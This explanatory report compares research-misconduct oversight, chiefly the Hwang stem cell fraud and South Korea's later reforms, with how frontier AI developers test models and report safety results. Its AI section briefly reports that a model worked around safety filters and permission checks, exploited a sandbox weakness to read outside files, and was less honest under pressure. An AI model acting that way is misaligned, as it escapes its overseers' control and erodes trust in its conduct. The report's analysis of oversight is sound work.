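# What research scandals teach about building oversight for frontier AI labs

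## What counts as misconduct, and how AI developers report safety results

Research oversight consists of the rules, committees and inspections that universities, funders and governments use to try to keep research honest and its participants safe. Biomedical research has one of the most developed oversight systems, and much of it followed scandals. The United States wrote its rules on human experiments after a whistleblower exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972. South Korea rebuilt its system after the stem cell researcher Woo Suk Hwang published fabricated results in 2004 and 2005.

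Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it deceives users or evades control. Safety results are the findings they publish from these tests and about the model's safeguards. Regulators, customers and investors rely on safety results, but the company that reports one has usually designed and run the test itself and stood to profit from a reassuring answer, a conflict of interest with which biomedicine has decades of experience.

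### Misconduct under US federal rules

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at any stage from the proposal to the published report. Fabrication is inventing data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data so that the record no longer accurately represents the research. A scientist who deletes the unfavorable half of a real dataset has therefore falsified it. Plagiarism, the use of other people's words or ideas without credit, matters little for AI safety results.

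A false result is not enough for a finding of misconduct. The institution must show that, more likely than not, the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. HHS excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The term "recklessly" is hard to apply. HHS now defines it as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Spector-Bagdady's *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* describes a 2018 case in which an administrative law judge ruled that a researcher named Kreipke had been reckless. He had joined a laboratory that he knew kept disorganised records, then used its material in grants, articles and posters, assuming it was reliable.

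An older dispute had the opposite outcome. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the biologist David Baltimore and colleagues published a paper in *Cell* that a junior colleague, Margot O'Toole, soon challenged. Investigators found Imanishi-Kari's records scattered around the laboratory, and the authors retracted the paper in 1991, but the misconduct case against them failed. Spector-Bagdady attributes this to a lack of intent and points out that the outcome did not help the people who had relied on the data, including the junior biologist who spent a year trying to replicate the work.

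Misrepresentation is a wider category that includes such cases. It means any report that gives readers a false picture of the evidence by inventing, altering, omitting or overstating it, whether or not anyone can show intent. Using the word does not accuse anyone of fraud. It suits AI safety results because a careless omission can mislead a government deciding whether to trust a model just as badly as a deliberate one.

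The federal definition also covers only some research. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the misconduct rule in force in August 2026 applies to biomedical or behavioural research that has, or seeks, support from the US Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The rule doesn't cover a company that tests its own AI model with its own money.

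### Four kinds of check, and when each acts

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews studies on people before they start. It considers the risks to participants and whether they will understand what they are joining and be free to refuse. The United States wrote its rules for these boards in response to the Tuskegee study, in which Public Health Service researchers deceived Black men with syphilis for forty years and withheld treatment from them. A researcher who skips the required steps breaks the rules even if nobody is harmed. An IRB can review a study again while it runs, but its job is to protect participants, and it does not normally check the reported results against the researchers' notebooks.

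A research integrity committee acts after someone has made an allegation. Under the federal rule, the institution first decides whether the allegation is specific and credible enough to pursue. It then secures the records, where possible before or when it notifies the accused, and moves from a preliminary inquiry to a full investigation with recorded interviews. The work is slow, and HHS estimates that it takes 160 hours to secure the records and open an inquiry, 300 hours to record and transcribe the interviews, and another 160 hours to write the final report. The committee has some leverage, because knowingly destroying the relevant records after learning of the allegation is evidence of misconduct.

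In a data audit, someone who did not produce the results compares them with the raw data, meaning the original notebooks, samples or logs. An audit can happen before publication, on a regular schedule or in response to a suspicion. Scientific journals have traditionally not audited data. After the Harvard cardiologist John Darsee was found to have fabricated data in many papers, Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that editors "have no choice but to assume" honest reporting, and that asking authors for primary data would probably "poison the air". In 2020 the same journal and *The Lancet* published articles on Covid-19 patients that supposedly drew on data from 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization paused clinical trials in response. Under questioning, the lead authors admitted that they had never seen the data, which Spector-Bagdady describes as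 entirely fabricated.

A whistleblower channel is a defined route for insiders to report wrongdoing, with rules on who receives the report and how they protect the person who made it. Insiders can use it at any time, before publication or years later, and they often know where to look when a committee or an auditor does not. HHS requires institutions to take reasonable steps to protect complainants from retaliation if they reasonably believed their allegations. Outsiders learn about these channels at AI companies partly through voluntary surveys. For example, the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI developers, has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies.

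### One safety result, from test design to publication

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable is for the general public and Mythos is for vetted organisations. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which contains some 200 pages of findings, reports that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall on an "automated behavioral audit" than another Claude model, Opus 5, and less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Misaligned behaviour is conduct the developer did not want, such as misleading users or cooperating with misuse.

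The process that produced that sentence began with test design. In audits of this type, as Anthropic has described them for earlier models, one AI model sets up situations in which the tested model might misbehave, and another grades the resulting conversations. Anthropic's staff choose the situations, the grading instructions and which behaviours count as bad. Outsiders can read a description of the method and, in this card, a section on its possible blind spots, but they seldom get the complete prompts and instructions.

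Someone must then choose which version of the model to test. Developers save many snapshots during training and also keep "helpful-only" versions with no safeguards. Anthropic states that its figures come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that it notes which configuration it tested. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with more permissive safeguards, but in its notes on evaluation it describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards. A reader cannot be sure from these passages alone that a Mythos figure describes what vetted customers receive, and members of the public cannot try Mythos because they have access only to Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company kept the same two-level arrangement for its November release.

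The audit produces transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. They are the raw data, like the entries in a laboratory notebook. The developer holds them and chooses which excerpts outsiders see. It also holds the logs of the model's daily use inside the company. Anthropic reports, for example, that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outsider would need the logs to verify that percentage.

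Scoring turns transcripts into numbers, and here too the developer selects the grader and decides which scores should cause alarm. Outsiders normally see totals, averages and charts. A different test in the same card shows how much judgement this step involves. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models from one another) and measured effects on simulated people. Anthropic disclosed this reasoning, which is plausible, but the company still made the decision itself.

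Staff next condense the results into an internal summary for the people who decide on release. Outsiders rarely see the drafts or learn who disagreed. The public sees the system card and, at some companies, a risk report, in which the developer makes its case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has passages removed, but reviewers such as METR, an independent evaluation group, can see more.

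Outside testers are the main exception to the developer's control. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, but it also gave versions of the model to external evaluators and considered their input in the launch decision. One evaluator saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Outside testers still need the developer to give them access, and readers have only the developer's account unless the testers publish their own.

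Anthropic's safety reporting is close to the best among AI developers. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks or on settings that the public cannot use, but that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google do about model comparisons and about test answers leaking into training data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader would need to check each type of claim. To check that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a reader would need the prompts, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and the exact model version, among other things. Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to the raters. When they report that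 expert testers found no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed weapons test could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose confidential review for such material, or weaker claims where even that is impossible.

### How a safety result can mislead

A safety result can go wrong at any point on this path. Seven kinds of misrepresentation cover most of the possibilities:

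- An invented run. Someone reports a test that nobody carried out, or a thousand audit conversations where there were two hundred. In biomedicine this would be fabrication.
- Altered scores. Someone edits the grades, or tries several graders and reports only the kindest. This is falsification.
- Omitted incidents. Staff leave the worst transcripts out of the count or out of the card. The federal definition of falsification reaches this as well, if the omission distorts the record and the person had the required state of mind.
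- A tested model that differs from the released one. The figures are real but belong to another snapshot or another level of safeguards.
- Weak testing. Testers give the model too few attempts, poor tools or too little time, and then report that it lacks a dangerous ability. Done deliberately, this could count as manipulating a research process. Done carelessly, it would often pass as honest error.
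- A safeguard described but not operating. A developer describes a filter or a monitor that its staff have switched off, or never connected to part of the traffic.
- A conclusion stronger than the evidence. Every number is accurate, but "low risk" does not follow from them. A company can usually defend this as a difference of opinion.

The best-known mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model involved a capability score, not a safety result. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous chatbot answers. The entry was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned to please human voters, not the model that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It later listed the downloadable version, which ranked around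 32nd. Meta had not made up the score, and its announcement did include the word "experimental", but readers who took the ranking to describe the released model were mistaken.

A similar allegation about safety tests rests on inference. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson said that an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning product, ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and the newsletter concluded that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google had also said that it ran additional safety evaluations before the launch, so the timing is suggestive but does not prove the allegation.

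Overstated conclusions are harder to tell apart from defensible ones. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. But OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Someone could accept all the test scores and still doubt that they justified leaving the safeguards out.

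### Whether anyone has proved fabrication

As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or official inquiry is known to have found that a frontier AI developer fabricated safety data. The closest thing to such a finding is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and monitoring. Those allegations remain unproved.

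Companies have publicly corrected some of their own mistakes. A day after publishing its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic (2026) removed a quotation it had credited to that model, which came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. OpenAI (2026) keeps a similar log for GPT-6 Astra, and noted in September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Companies also publish unflattering results. Anthropic reported, for example, that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. This is some evidence against the idea that developers hide every bad finding.

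The lack of a proven case of fabrication at an AI developer is still weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be in biomedicine, where a committee can take custody of the notebooks. An outsider who suspected a developer of fabricating a run would need the transcripts, and the federal misconduct rule gives nobody the power to demand them when the company paid for the research itself.

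## The Hwang affair: how fabricated stem cell results passed every check

Woo Suk Hwang, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, was the most celebrated researcher in South Korea in 2005. The university could demand his raw data. Its investigators took samples from his laboratory, sent them to three independent organisations for DNA tests and read his team's records. According to the university, they worked from 15 December 2005 to 9 January 2006. In that time they established that the evidence for his human cloning work was false. *Science*, one of the world's leading journals, had published the first of his two papers almost two years earlier.

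### One cloned line, then eleven

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and doctors hope to grow replacement tissue from them. A patient's immune system would be less likely to reject cells that carried the patient's own DNA, and Hwang said he had made such cells by cloning. In the method he described, a researcher removes the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a human egg and replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. If the egg develops for several days, it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. Researchers can take stem cells from the blastocyst and keep them dividing in a dish as a "line".

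The 2004 paper reported one such line, NT-1, from 242 eggs that 16 women had donated. The 2005 paper reported making eleven lines from 185 eggs for patients with diseases or spinal injuries. On those figures, the team had improved in little more than a year from one line per 242 eggs to one per 17, which made treatment look practical.

A DNA fingerprint, a profile of highly variable stretches of DNA, could show whether a line was a clone, because a clone's fingerprint should match that of the person who gave the body cell. The team also had to show that the cells could form many tissues. Stem cells should form embryoid bodies, which are clumps that start to specialise in a dish, and teratomas, which are tumours of mixed tissue that grow when researchers inject the cells into mice.

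The 2004 paper had an extra problem because the egg and the body cell supposedly came from the same woman. An unfertilised egg sometimes starts to divide without any cloning (parthenogenesis), and the resulting cells would also carry only her DNA. Hwang's team admitted that they could not completely exclude this. *Rise and fall*, Cyranoski's (2006) history of the affair for *Nature*, reports that experts thought the DNA fingerprints made parthenogenesis less likely.

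### How the team faked the evidence

The DNA comparison should start from two tubes, one with the patient's own cells and one with cells from the cloned line. A former member of Hwang's group testified to investigators at the University of Pittsburgh, where Hwang's American co-author Gerald Schatten worked, that for lines 4 to 11 he had received two tubes of the same material, presumably from the patient. He extracted the DNA, and the fingerprints matched because both tubes held cells from the same person. The university's *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006) also records testimony that some published pairs matched even in their background noise, which should differ between two separate samples.

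An auditor who compared the published fingerprints with the machine's output might have found nothing wrong, because the machine had correctly measured what was in the tubes. The deception happened just before the measurement, and proving it required fresh samples of the cells. The equivalent at an AI developer would be running a genuine test on the wrong model.

The photographs were cruder. The same witness said that the team, at Hwang's insistence, photographed cells from lines 2 and 3 and presented them as lines 4 to 11. Four pairs of photographs in the online supplement appeared to be duplicates with different labels. The pictures of embryoid bodies came from ordinary stem cell lines derived from fertilised embryos. The paper claimed teratomas for seven lines. A correction in November 2005 reduced that to three, and the witness said that the team had tested only two.

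McCook's *Hwang faked results, says panel* reports the Seoul committee's interim finding of 23 December that only two of the eleven lines existed when the team submitted the paper in March 2005. Contamination had reportedly destroyed four others that January, the team had not confirmed three more as stem cells, and there were no records of the last two. Six days later, according to BioEd Online, the committee announced that the two surviving lines matched embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), not the patients.

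Those cells came from MizMedi Hospital, a fertility clinic in Seoul that cultured stem cells for the project. Sun Jong Kim, a MizMedi researcher who worked in Hwang's laboratory, confessed to mixing cells from fertilised embryos with the cloned ones to make it look as though viable lines had formed. In *Making matters of fraud*, which draws partly on the prosecutors' and universities' reports, the historian Park (2020) says that Kim multiplied the images at Hwang's explicit direction but mixed the cells without specific instructions, under pressure to produce results. Hwang may therefore have believed that two of his lines were genuine while knowing that the paper's claim of eleven was false.

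The committee's final report of 10 January 2006 also covered the earlier paper. Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* reproduces passages in which the committee found that NT-1 did not match donor A, the woman the paper gave as its source, and that the published photographs showed MizMedi's stem cells. The committee traced the line to parthenogenesis, a possibility the authors had played down. It also found that the team counted the first small colony of cells as a finished line and kept no record of further tests to confirm it, a gap that an ordinary inspection of the notebooks would have revealed.

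At a televised press conference that month, Hwang said that MizMedi's researchers had "completely cheated" him, according to California Healthline's *Researcher Hwang Apologizes for Fabricated Stem Cell Evidence in Articles*. MizMedi denied it. The committee had already considered whether someone had switched the cells, and concluded that a switch could not explain the parthenogenetic line or the faked DNA fingerprints. Hwang's dog Snuppy was a genuine clone.

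### The missing eggs

The two papers together reported 427 eggs. The university's committee counted 2,061 from 129 women. A month later the National Bioethics Committee, a government advisory body, counted 2,221 from 119, and prosecutors later counted 2,236 from 136, according to BioEdge's *Hwang's egg count rises*. The prosecutors' figure overstates the gap because, as Bioethics Today's *All Those Surprised, Please Raise Your Hands* notes, it runs to December 2005 and so includes eggs that arrived after the second paper came out. The Korea Times' *Hwang Forced Researcher to Donate Eggs* (2006) reports that the television programme *PD Notebook* put the number used for the two papers at more than 1,600, still nearly four times the number disclosed. Leaving out the failures made cloning look far more efficient than it would have been even if every cell line had been real.

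It also concealed how many women had undergone a painful and potentially risky procedure. Two of them were junior researchers in Hwang's laboratory. The team had circulated a consent form in May 2003 and collected signatures from its female technicians, and Hwang accompanied one donor to the hospital. She later told a colleague that she regretted donating and was frightened at having to clone with her own egg. The National Bioethics Committee concluded that Hwang had coerced both researchers, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005*.

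*Nature* reported in May 2004 that two donors might have come from the laboratory. Hwang denied it, but Pincock reports in *Hwang admits ethics lapses* that Hwang knew at the time that it was true.

### What each check examined

*Science* sent both papers to expert referees, who saw the manuscripts and the figures the authors had chosen. After the retraction, the journal asked six scientists and editors, chaired by the Stanford chemist John Brauman, to review how it had handled the papers. *Committee review of stem-cell fraud finds editors followed all rules* (American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2006) reports that the editors had made more effort with them than with most papers. But referees look for errors in logic, flawed experiments and conflicts with earlier findings, as Brauman explained in The Vindicator's *Panel*. Hwang's papers gave them little to object to, because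 other scientists had already cloned sheep, mice and cows, most biologists expected human cells to behave similarly, and his methods were conventional.

Brauman's committee recommended that the journal identify high-risk papers, such as those with surprising findings or those likely to draw political attention, and demand more of the primary data behind them. It also proposed auditing selected papers and some chosen at random. The journal had received about 12,000 submissions in 2005, and the committee thought it impossible to examine all of them this closely. Donald Kennedy, the editor, accepted the main findings.

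In *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, an editorial in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, Rossner objected that a journal should apply the same standards to every paper it publishes. His journal already screened all images in accepted manuscripts for manipulation. Kennedy insisted that such screening would have found nothing in Hwang's manuscripts, but Rossner published an example to show that it would have. Rossner has the stronger argument, because anyone who compared the pictures could see that some were duplicates. Screening would probably not have revealed the duplicate tubes, but an unexplained pair of matching photographs might have led an editor to ask for the cells.

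Visitors to the laboratory missed the fraud, as the referees had. Kennedy said that American scientists who had been there were astonished by it, according to VOA. Park explains that such visitors saw rows of technicians working on eggs from cows, pigs and dogs. Hwang decided who could see what, and kept the human stem cells in a separate, secure place. Failed attempts to repeat the work did not expose the fraud either, because people assumed that the other groups lacked Hwang's supply of eggs or his technicians' dexterity.

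The IRB at Hanyang University's hospital in Seoul reviewed the egg donations for the 2004 study. Checking the DNA evidence was outside its remit, but it also failed to protect the donors. The National Bioethics Committee found that hospitals collecting eggs for Hwang often used informal consent forms and that women had not been fully informed about the procedure. Hanyang's medical centre was itself one of the suppliers and, according to BioEdge, handed over eggs without the donors' consent.

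A second IRB, at the University of Pittsburgh, never reviewed the substance of the work. According to Park, who draws on a local newspaper's investigation, Schatten told the board that the project involved no identifiable human subjects. The board accepted this and ruled that it had no jurisdiction. But Korean law required at least one researcher to be able to trace the donors. The board's letter was dated 16 March 2005, a day after the authors submitted the paper.

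Schatten had the best chance of any outsider to notice something wrong. He wrote every draft of the 2005 paper, though he hadn't done any of the experiments, and exchanged emails or calls with Hwang almost daily. He once insisted on receiving the teratoma plates, but when data changed between two versions of the same table, he did not ask why. When Hwang told him in mid-January that the cells had been contaminated, he accepted the assurance that this was a minor nuisance. The Pittsburgh investigators pointed out that a laboratory starting new lines in late January could not have grown and analysed them by 15 March, which Schatten could have worked out from what he already knew.

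He also signed a cover letter stating that all 25 authors had read and approved the manuscript, though probably only a few had. The investigators thought that if more of the authors had read it, someone might have caught the fabrication.

Schatten gained from the paper's success. He accepted $40,000 in honoraria from Hwang within 15 months, including $10,000 in cash at a press conference, and asked him for $200,000 in laboratory funding. The investigators found no evidence that he knew of the fabrication, but they ruled that he had shirked his responsibilities. They called this "research misbehavior" because it fell outside their university's definition of misconduct. That definition was nearly the same as the federal one, and it did not cover a senior author who vouches for data he has not checked.

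Before the scandal, Seoul National University had no office to handle research misconduct, so a member of Hwang's laboratory who had doubts could not take them to anyone there whose job was to hear them. The university also had a stake in his success. In October 2005, its hospital became the headquarters of the World Stem Cell Hub, an international bank of stem cell lines that Hwang was to head.

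The science ministry and other parts of the government judged Hwang mainly by his public achievements. They had supported him before he had published much. Cyranoski notes that the cloned cow that made him famous in 1999 had no peer-reviewed paper behind it. After his work appeared in *Science* in 2004, the ministry appears to have treated publication there as proof, although the journal's referees had never seen the raw data. A Korean scientist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *What's next for Korea's stem-cell research?* put the cost of the lesson at $50 million, the total the government had advanced for Hwang's laboratory.

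### How the fraud came out

The first public doubts were about the eggs. In February 2004 Womenlink, a Korean women's organisation, asked how Hwang could have obtained 242 of them, but few people in Korea paid attention. Then Young June Ryu, a doctor and the second author on the 2004 paper, approached a civic group called the Center for Democracy in Science and Technology. Ryu had led the human stem cell team, recorded egg deliveries and looked after the frozen cells, and had left once *Science* accepted the paper.

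When Ryu learned in spring 2005 that the journal was about to report eleven new lines, he did not believe the result. He knew how long one line took to grow, and almost everyone with the necessary experience had left the laboratory. He was also alarmed that Hwang planned to try the cells on patients, including a ten-year-old boy whose tissue Ryu had taken. On 1 June 2005, with strong grounds for suspicion but no proof, he contacted a producer of *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the broadcaster MBC.

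The programme spent months looking for it. In October its reporters filmed Sun Jong Kim, who had moved to Schatten's laboratory in Pittsburgh, making an admission about the work, according to EBSCO's *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells*. They also pressed Hwang to let outsiders test his cells. An independent laboratory compared DNA from some of the cell lines with DNA from the patients' hair, and the results cast doubt on whether the lines came from those patients.

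On 11 November Schatten learned that at least one egg donor had worked for Hwang, which Hwang had denied to him three days earlier. Schatten publicly ended the collaboration. Later that month Sung Il Roh, a fertility specialist at MizMedi and a co-author, admitted that women had been paid for eggs, although the 2005 paper had stated that they had not. On 24 November Hwang apologised for the egg donations and resigned from his official posts but continued to defend the science.

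The public turned on MBC. All of *PD Notebook*'s sponsors withdrew their advertisements and callers threatened its staff, according to BioEdge. People close to President Moo Hyun Roh also attacked the network. On 7 December MBC suspended the programme and shelved a broadcast about the false data. The programme's reporters had partly brought this on themselves by treating researchers aggressively, which The Korea Times gave as the reason for the four-week suspension.

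By then the evidence no longer depended on one programme. In early December young scientists began posting anonymously on the forum of the Biological Research Information Center (BRIC), a website for Korean biologists. They pointed out repeated photographs and then suspicious DNA fingerprints. They could do this without access to the laboratory because *Science* had put large files of supporting data online with the paper. Hwang told the journal that the duplicate images were unintentional errors.

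On 10 December Schatten heard directly from a witness that lines 4 to 11 did not exist, and two days later he asked *Science* to begin a retraction. Roh said publicly on 15 December that Hwang had fabricated key parts of the paper, according to a Reuters report that Bioethics Today reproduced. The university committee began work the same day. Hwang offered to resign from the university after the committee's first findings on 23 December, and *Science* retracted both papers on 12 January 2006.

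Ryu suffered for having been right. The civic group expected Hwang's supporters to attack him and tried to keep his name and whereabouts secret, but the supporters identified him. He lost his hospital job and spent months in hiding with his family. Park surmises that an egg donor, who was also working in Pittsburgh, told Schatten about the donations. She dropped out of sight for months and tried to settle in the United States. Neither could have relied on a protected channel inside the university, and Ryu's tip might have come to nothing if the reporters had been less stubborn.

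### The trial and the award

On 12 May 2006 prosecutors charged Hwang with embezzling research money and breaking the bioethics law. Many reports say that the court acquitted him of fraud, referring to a charge that he had used his false results to obtain money from corporate donors. Park's statement that nobody ever indicted him for fraud is about the scientific fraud itself, which prosecutors left to the university to punish.

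The Seoul Central District Court convicted Hwang of embezzlement and bioethics violations in October 2009, acquitted him of defrauding the donors and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. An appeal court kept the sentence suspended in December 2010. In 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed a suspended eighteen-month sentence. Park reports that Sun Jong Kim was the only person the courts found guilty over the scientific fraud.

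The state took even longer to withdraw its honours. Hwang received Korea's highest science award in 2004, which came with 300 million won (about $200,000 at 2026 rates). The government revoked it in 2020, but a court annulled that decision because of procedural flaws. The president approved a new revocation on 14 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't strips disgraced stem cell researcher of top science award* (2026).

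Hwang now runs a biotechnology centre in Abu Dhabi. He lost his Korean citizenship in April 2026 when he became a national of the United Arab Emirates, according to The Korea Times' *Disgraced stem cell scientist Hwang Woo-suk loses Korean citizenship* (2026). In November he said he had applied to regain it, according to the Korea Herald's *Stem cell researcher Hwang seeks to regain Korean citizenship* (2026).

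### One man, a national project or a global race

The simplest explanation is that Hwang was dishonest. Hak Soo Han, the producer whose team investigated him, blamed the fraud on "Hwang's personal desire" for a publication that would silence his doubters. The stem cell researcher Martin Pera observed that many people work honestly under the same pressures. Testimony that Hwang ordered the team to present two stem cell lines as eleven also supports this explanation. But he can't have done it alone. The Pittsburgh investigators thought it likely that several members of his group took part or knew, and Kim seems to have deceived Hwang as well as the public.

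*Ethical Modernization* (Jongyoung Kim and K. Park, 2013) calls the affair a "collective national failure". The government's money and praise help explain why Korean institutions ignored the early questions about eggs and why the public attacked the reporters. They explain the fabrication itself less well. John Darsee invented data at Harvard though no government treated him as a national hero, and other researchers in Seoul risked their careers to expose Hwang.

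Global competition explains the part of the failure that happened outside Korea. Schatten had been trying to clone monkeys and wanted Hwang's technique. He phoned the editors of *Science* to lobby for the 2004 paper without having seen its data. Park argues that the journal also had a political interest, because Kennedy used the Korean result to criticise American limits on stem cell research. There is no good evidence that this made the referees more lenient, and Brauman's committee found that the editors had taken extra care. Still, the journal, the co-author and the government all stood to gain if the result was true. Each could take confidence from the others, and none of them tested the cells.

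## What South Korea rebuilt after 2006, and how well it has worked

Before the Hwang affair, only 15 South Korean universities and research institutes had a system for checking allegations of plagiarism or fabricated results. By 2007 the number had risen to 96, according to press and ministry figures that McCook reported in *Korean crackdown on research*. The government has since extended the duty to have such a system to universities in general, and has added rules on notebooks, human eggs, informants and penalties. Finding out how often the new committees catch anyone is much harder than showing that they exist.

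### The rules, from 2007 to 2026

The science ministry issued its first guidelines for securing research ethics on 8 February 2007. Universities wrote matching rules within months. Myongji University's *Research Ethics and Integrity Committee Regulations* (2026) date from July 2007, and Hallym University's *Research Integrity Committee Regulations* (2025) from that August. The education ministry now issues the national guidelines under the Academic Promotion Act and rewrote them completely in 2023.

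The Ministry of Education's *Guidelines for Securing Research Ethics* (2023) require every university to have a research integrity committee of five to about fifteen members, train its researchers regularly and investigate allegations rigorously. The ministry has the most leverage where it funds the research. If it finds a university's report unconvincing, it can demand more work or investigate the case itself.

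The Korean definition of misconduct is wider than the American one. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but also undeserved or missing authorship, republishing one's own work for gain, obstructing an investigation, harming an informant, and any other conduct that seriously exceeds what the field accepts. A committee could arguably use that last category against a senior author who vouched for data he had not checked, as Gerald Schatten did for Hwang. Investigators weigh the researcher's intent, what the researcher gained, the amount of work affected and the customs of the field.

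South Korea's parliament had already passed a Bioethics and Safety Act in December 2003, before Hwang's first paper. In May 2008 it amended the act to require health checks for egg donors and to limit how often a woman could donate. *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* (Hyeon, An and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15 to 20% of Hwang's donors had developed hyperovulation syndrome, a complication of the hormone treatment. The amendment also provided for review committees at institutions doing life science research and kept the limited permission for cloning human embryos.

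*Defending Informed Consent* (Park, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further amendment in 2013 brought the Act closer to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people. By 2016 the country had introduced IRB review for all biomedical research, according to the bioethicist Ock-Joo Kim, whose forum remarks Hong summarised in *We Should Not Forget Lessons Learned from the Woo Suk Hwang's Case*. Many scientists objected that the law had gone too far, blocking basic research as well as clinical trials and allowing gene therapy studies only for certain diseases. Parliament eased some requirements in 2020. Hyeon and colleagues compare this tightening and easing of the rules to the swing of a pendulum.

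In June 2009, the government issued a guide to research notebooks for projects that it funded. The guide addressed a failure in the Hwang case, where the Seoul committee had found no records for two of Hwang's eleven cell lines. Notebooks are still part of official training. Hyo-bin Lee and In-ho Hwang's *Essential Reading on Research Ethics* (2024), a handbook for researchers on national projects, covers them in the same chapter as data management and reproducibility. A notebook rule makes it riskier to report an experiment that never took place, but it is less effective against the trick with the duplicate DNA samples, where the readings themselves were accurate.

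South Korea's general law on public-interest whistleblowers took effect in 2011. It protects people who report breaches of listed laws on subjects such as health, safety and the environment. A false figure in a paper may not break any of those laws, so someone who reports one may have to rely on the separate protections in the research guidelines.

The National Research and Development Innovation Act, in force since 2021, sets common rules for research funded by any government ministry. An institution must send the result of a misconduct case to the responsible ministry within ten days of confirming it. The government can currently ban an offender from its research programmes for up to ten years and impose a surcharge of up to five times the grant. In August 2026 parliament raised these limits to twenty years and thirty times the grant from March 2027, and gave officials an explicit basis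 for referring suspected crimes to the police or prosecutors. In explaining the higher surcharge, the science ministry cited taking students' wages and spending grants on private purposes as examples of serious abuse, according to iNews24's *Research Misconduct, Immediate Expulsion* (2026).

### What South Korea took from abroad

Korean officials studied American and European systems before writing these rules, and combined the parts they liked from several countries. In *Ethical Modernization*, Jongyoung Kim and K. Park call the result a "mixed model" adapted to Korean conditions. They avoid calling it a cross between the American and European systems because Europe has no single system to borrow from.

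South Korea's guidelines show American influence. Both countries define research misconduct mainly as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, leave the first investigation to the researcher's institution, and hold a short inquiry before a full investigation. The Korean guidelines also set a minimum for outside investigators and let the informant object to individual panel members. Sweden later transferred investigations to a national board, but South Korea did not.

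Kim and Park saw the reforms as part of a broader "ethical modernization", in which the Korean public tried to correct an economic model that had put growth first. This may well explain why the rules had public support. But the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which funded their study, was not a detached observer, since it had also published work on the government's misconduct guidelines. The study also came out in 2013, when the committees had been handling cases for only a few years.

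### How one allegation moves through the system

Suppose a doctoral student notices that two photographs in her professor's paper show the same cells under different labels. The National Research Foundation (NRF), South Korea's main funder of academic research, paid for the work. She can report the problem to her university, the NRF or the education ministry.

If she chooses the NRF, its staff first check that her report identifies the professor, the project and the paper and gives specific, credible evidence, and they ask her for anything missing. She may stay anonymous, but in that case experts review the report and she must leave some means of contact, such as an email address that does not identify her, according to the NRF's *Guide to Procedures for Suspected Research Misconduct* (2025). The education ministry explained in its *Notice on Revising the Research Ethics Guidelines* (2022)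 that it had tightened the conditions for anonymous reports in the latest version of its guidelines to filter out malicious reports.

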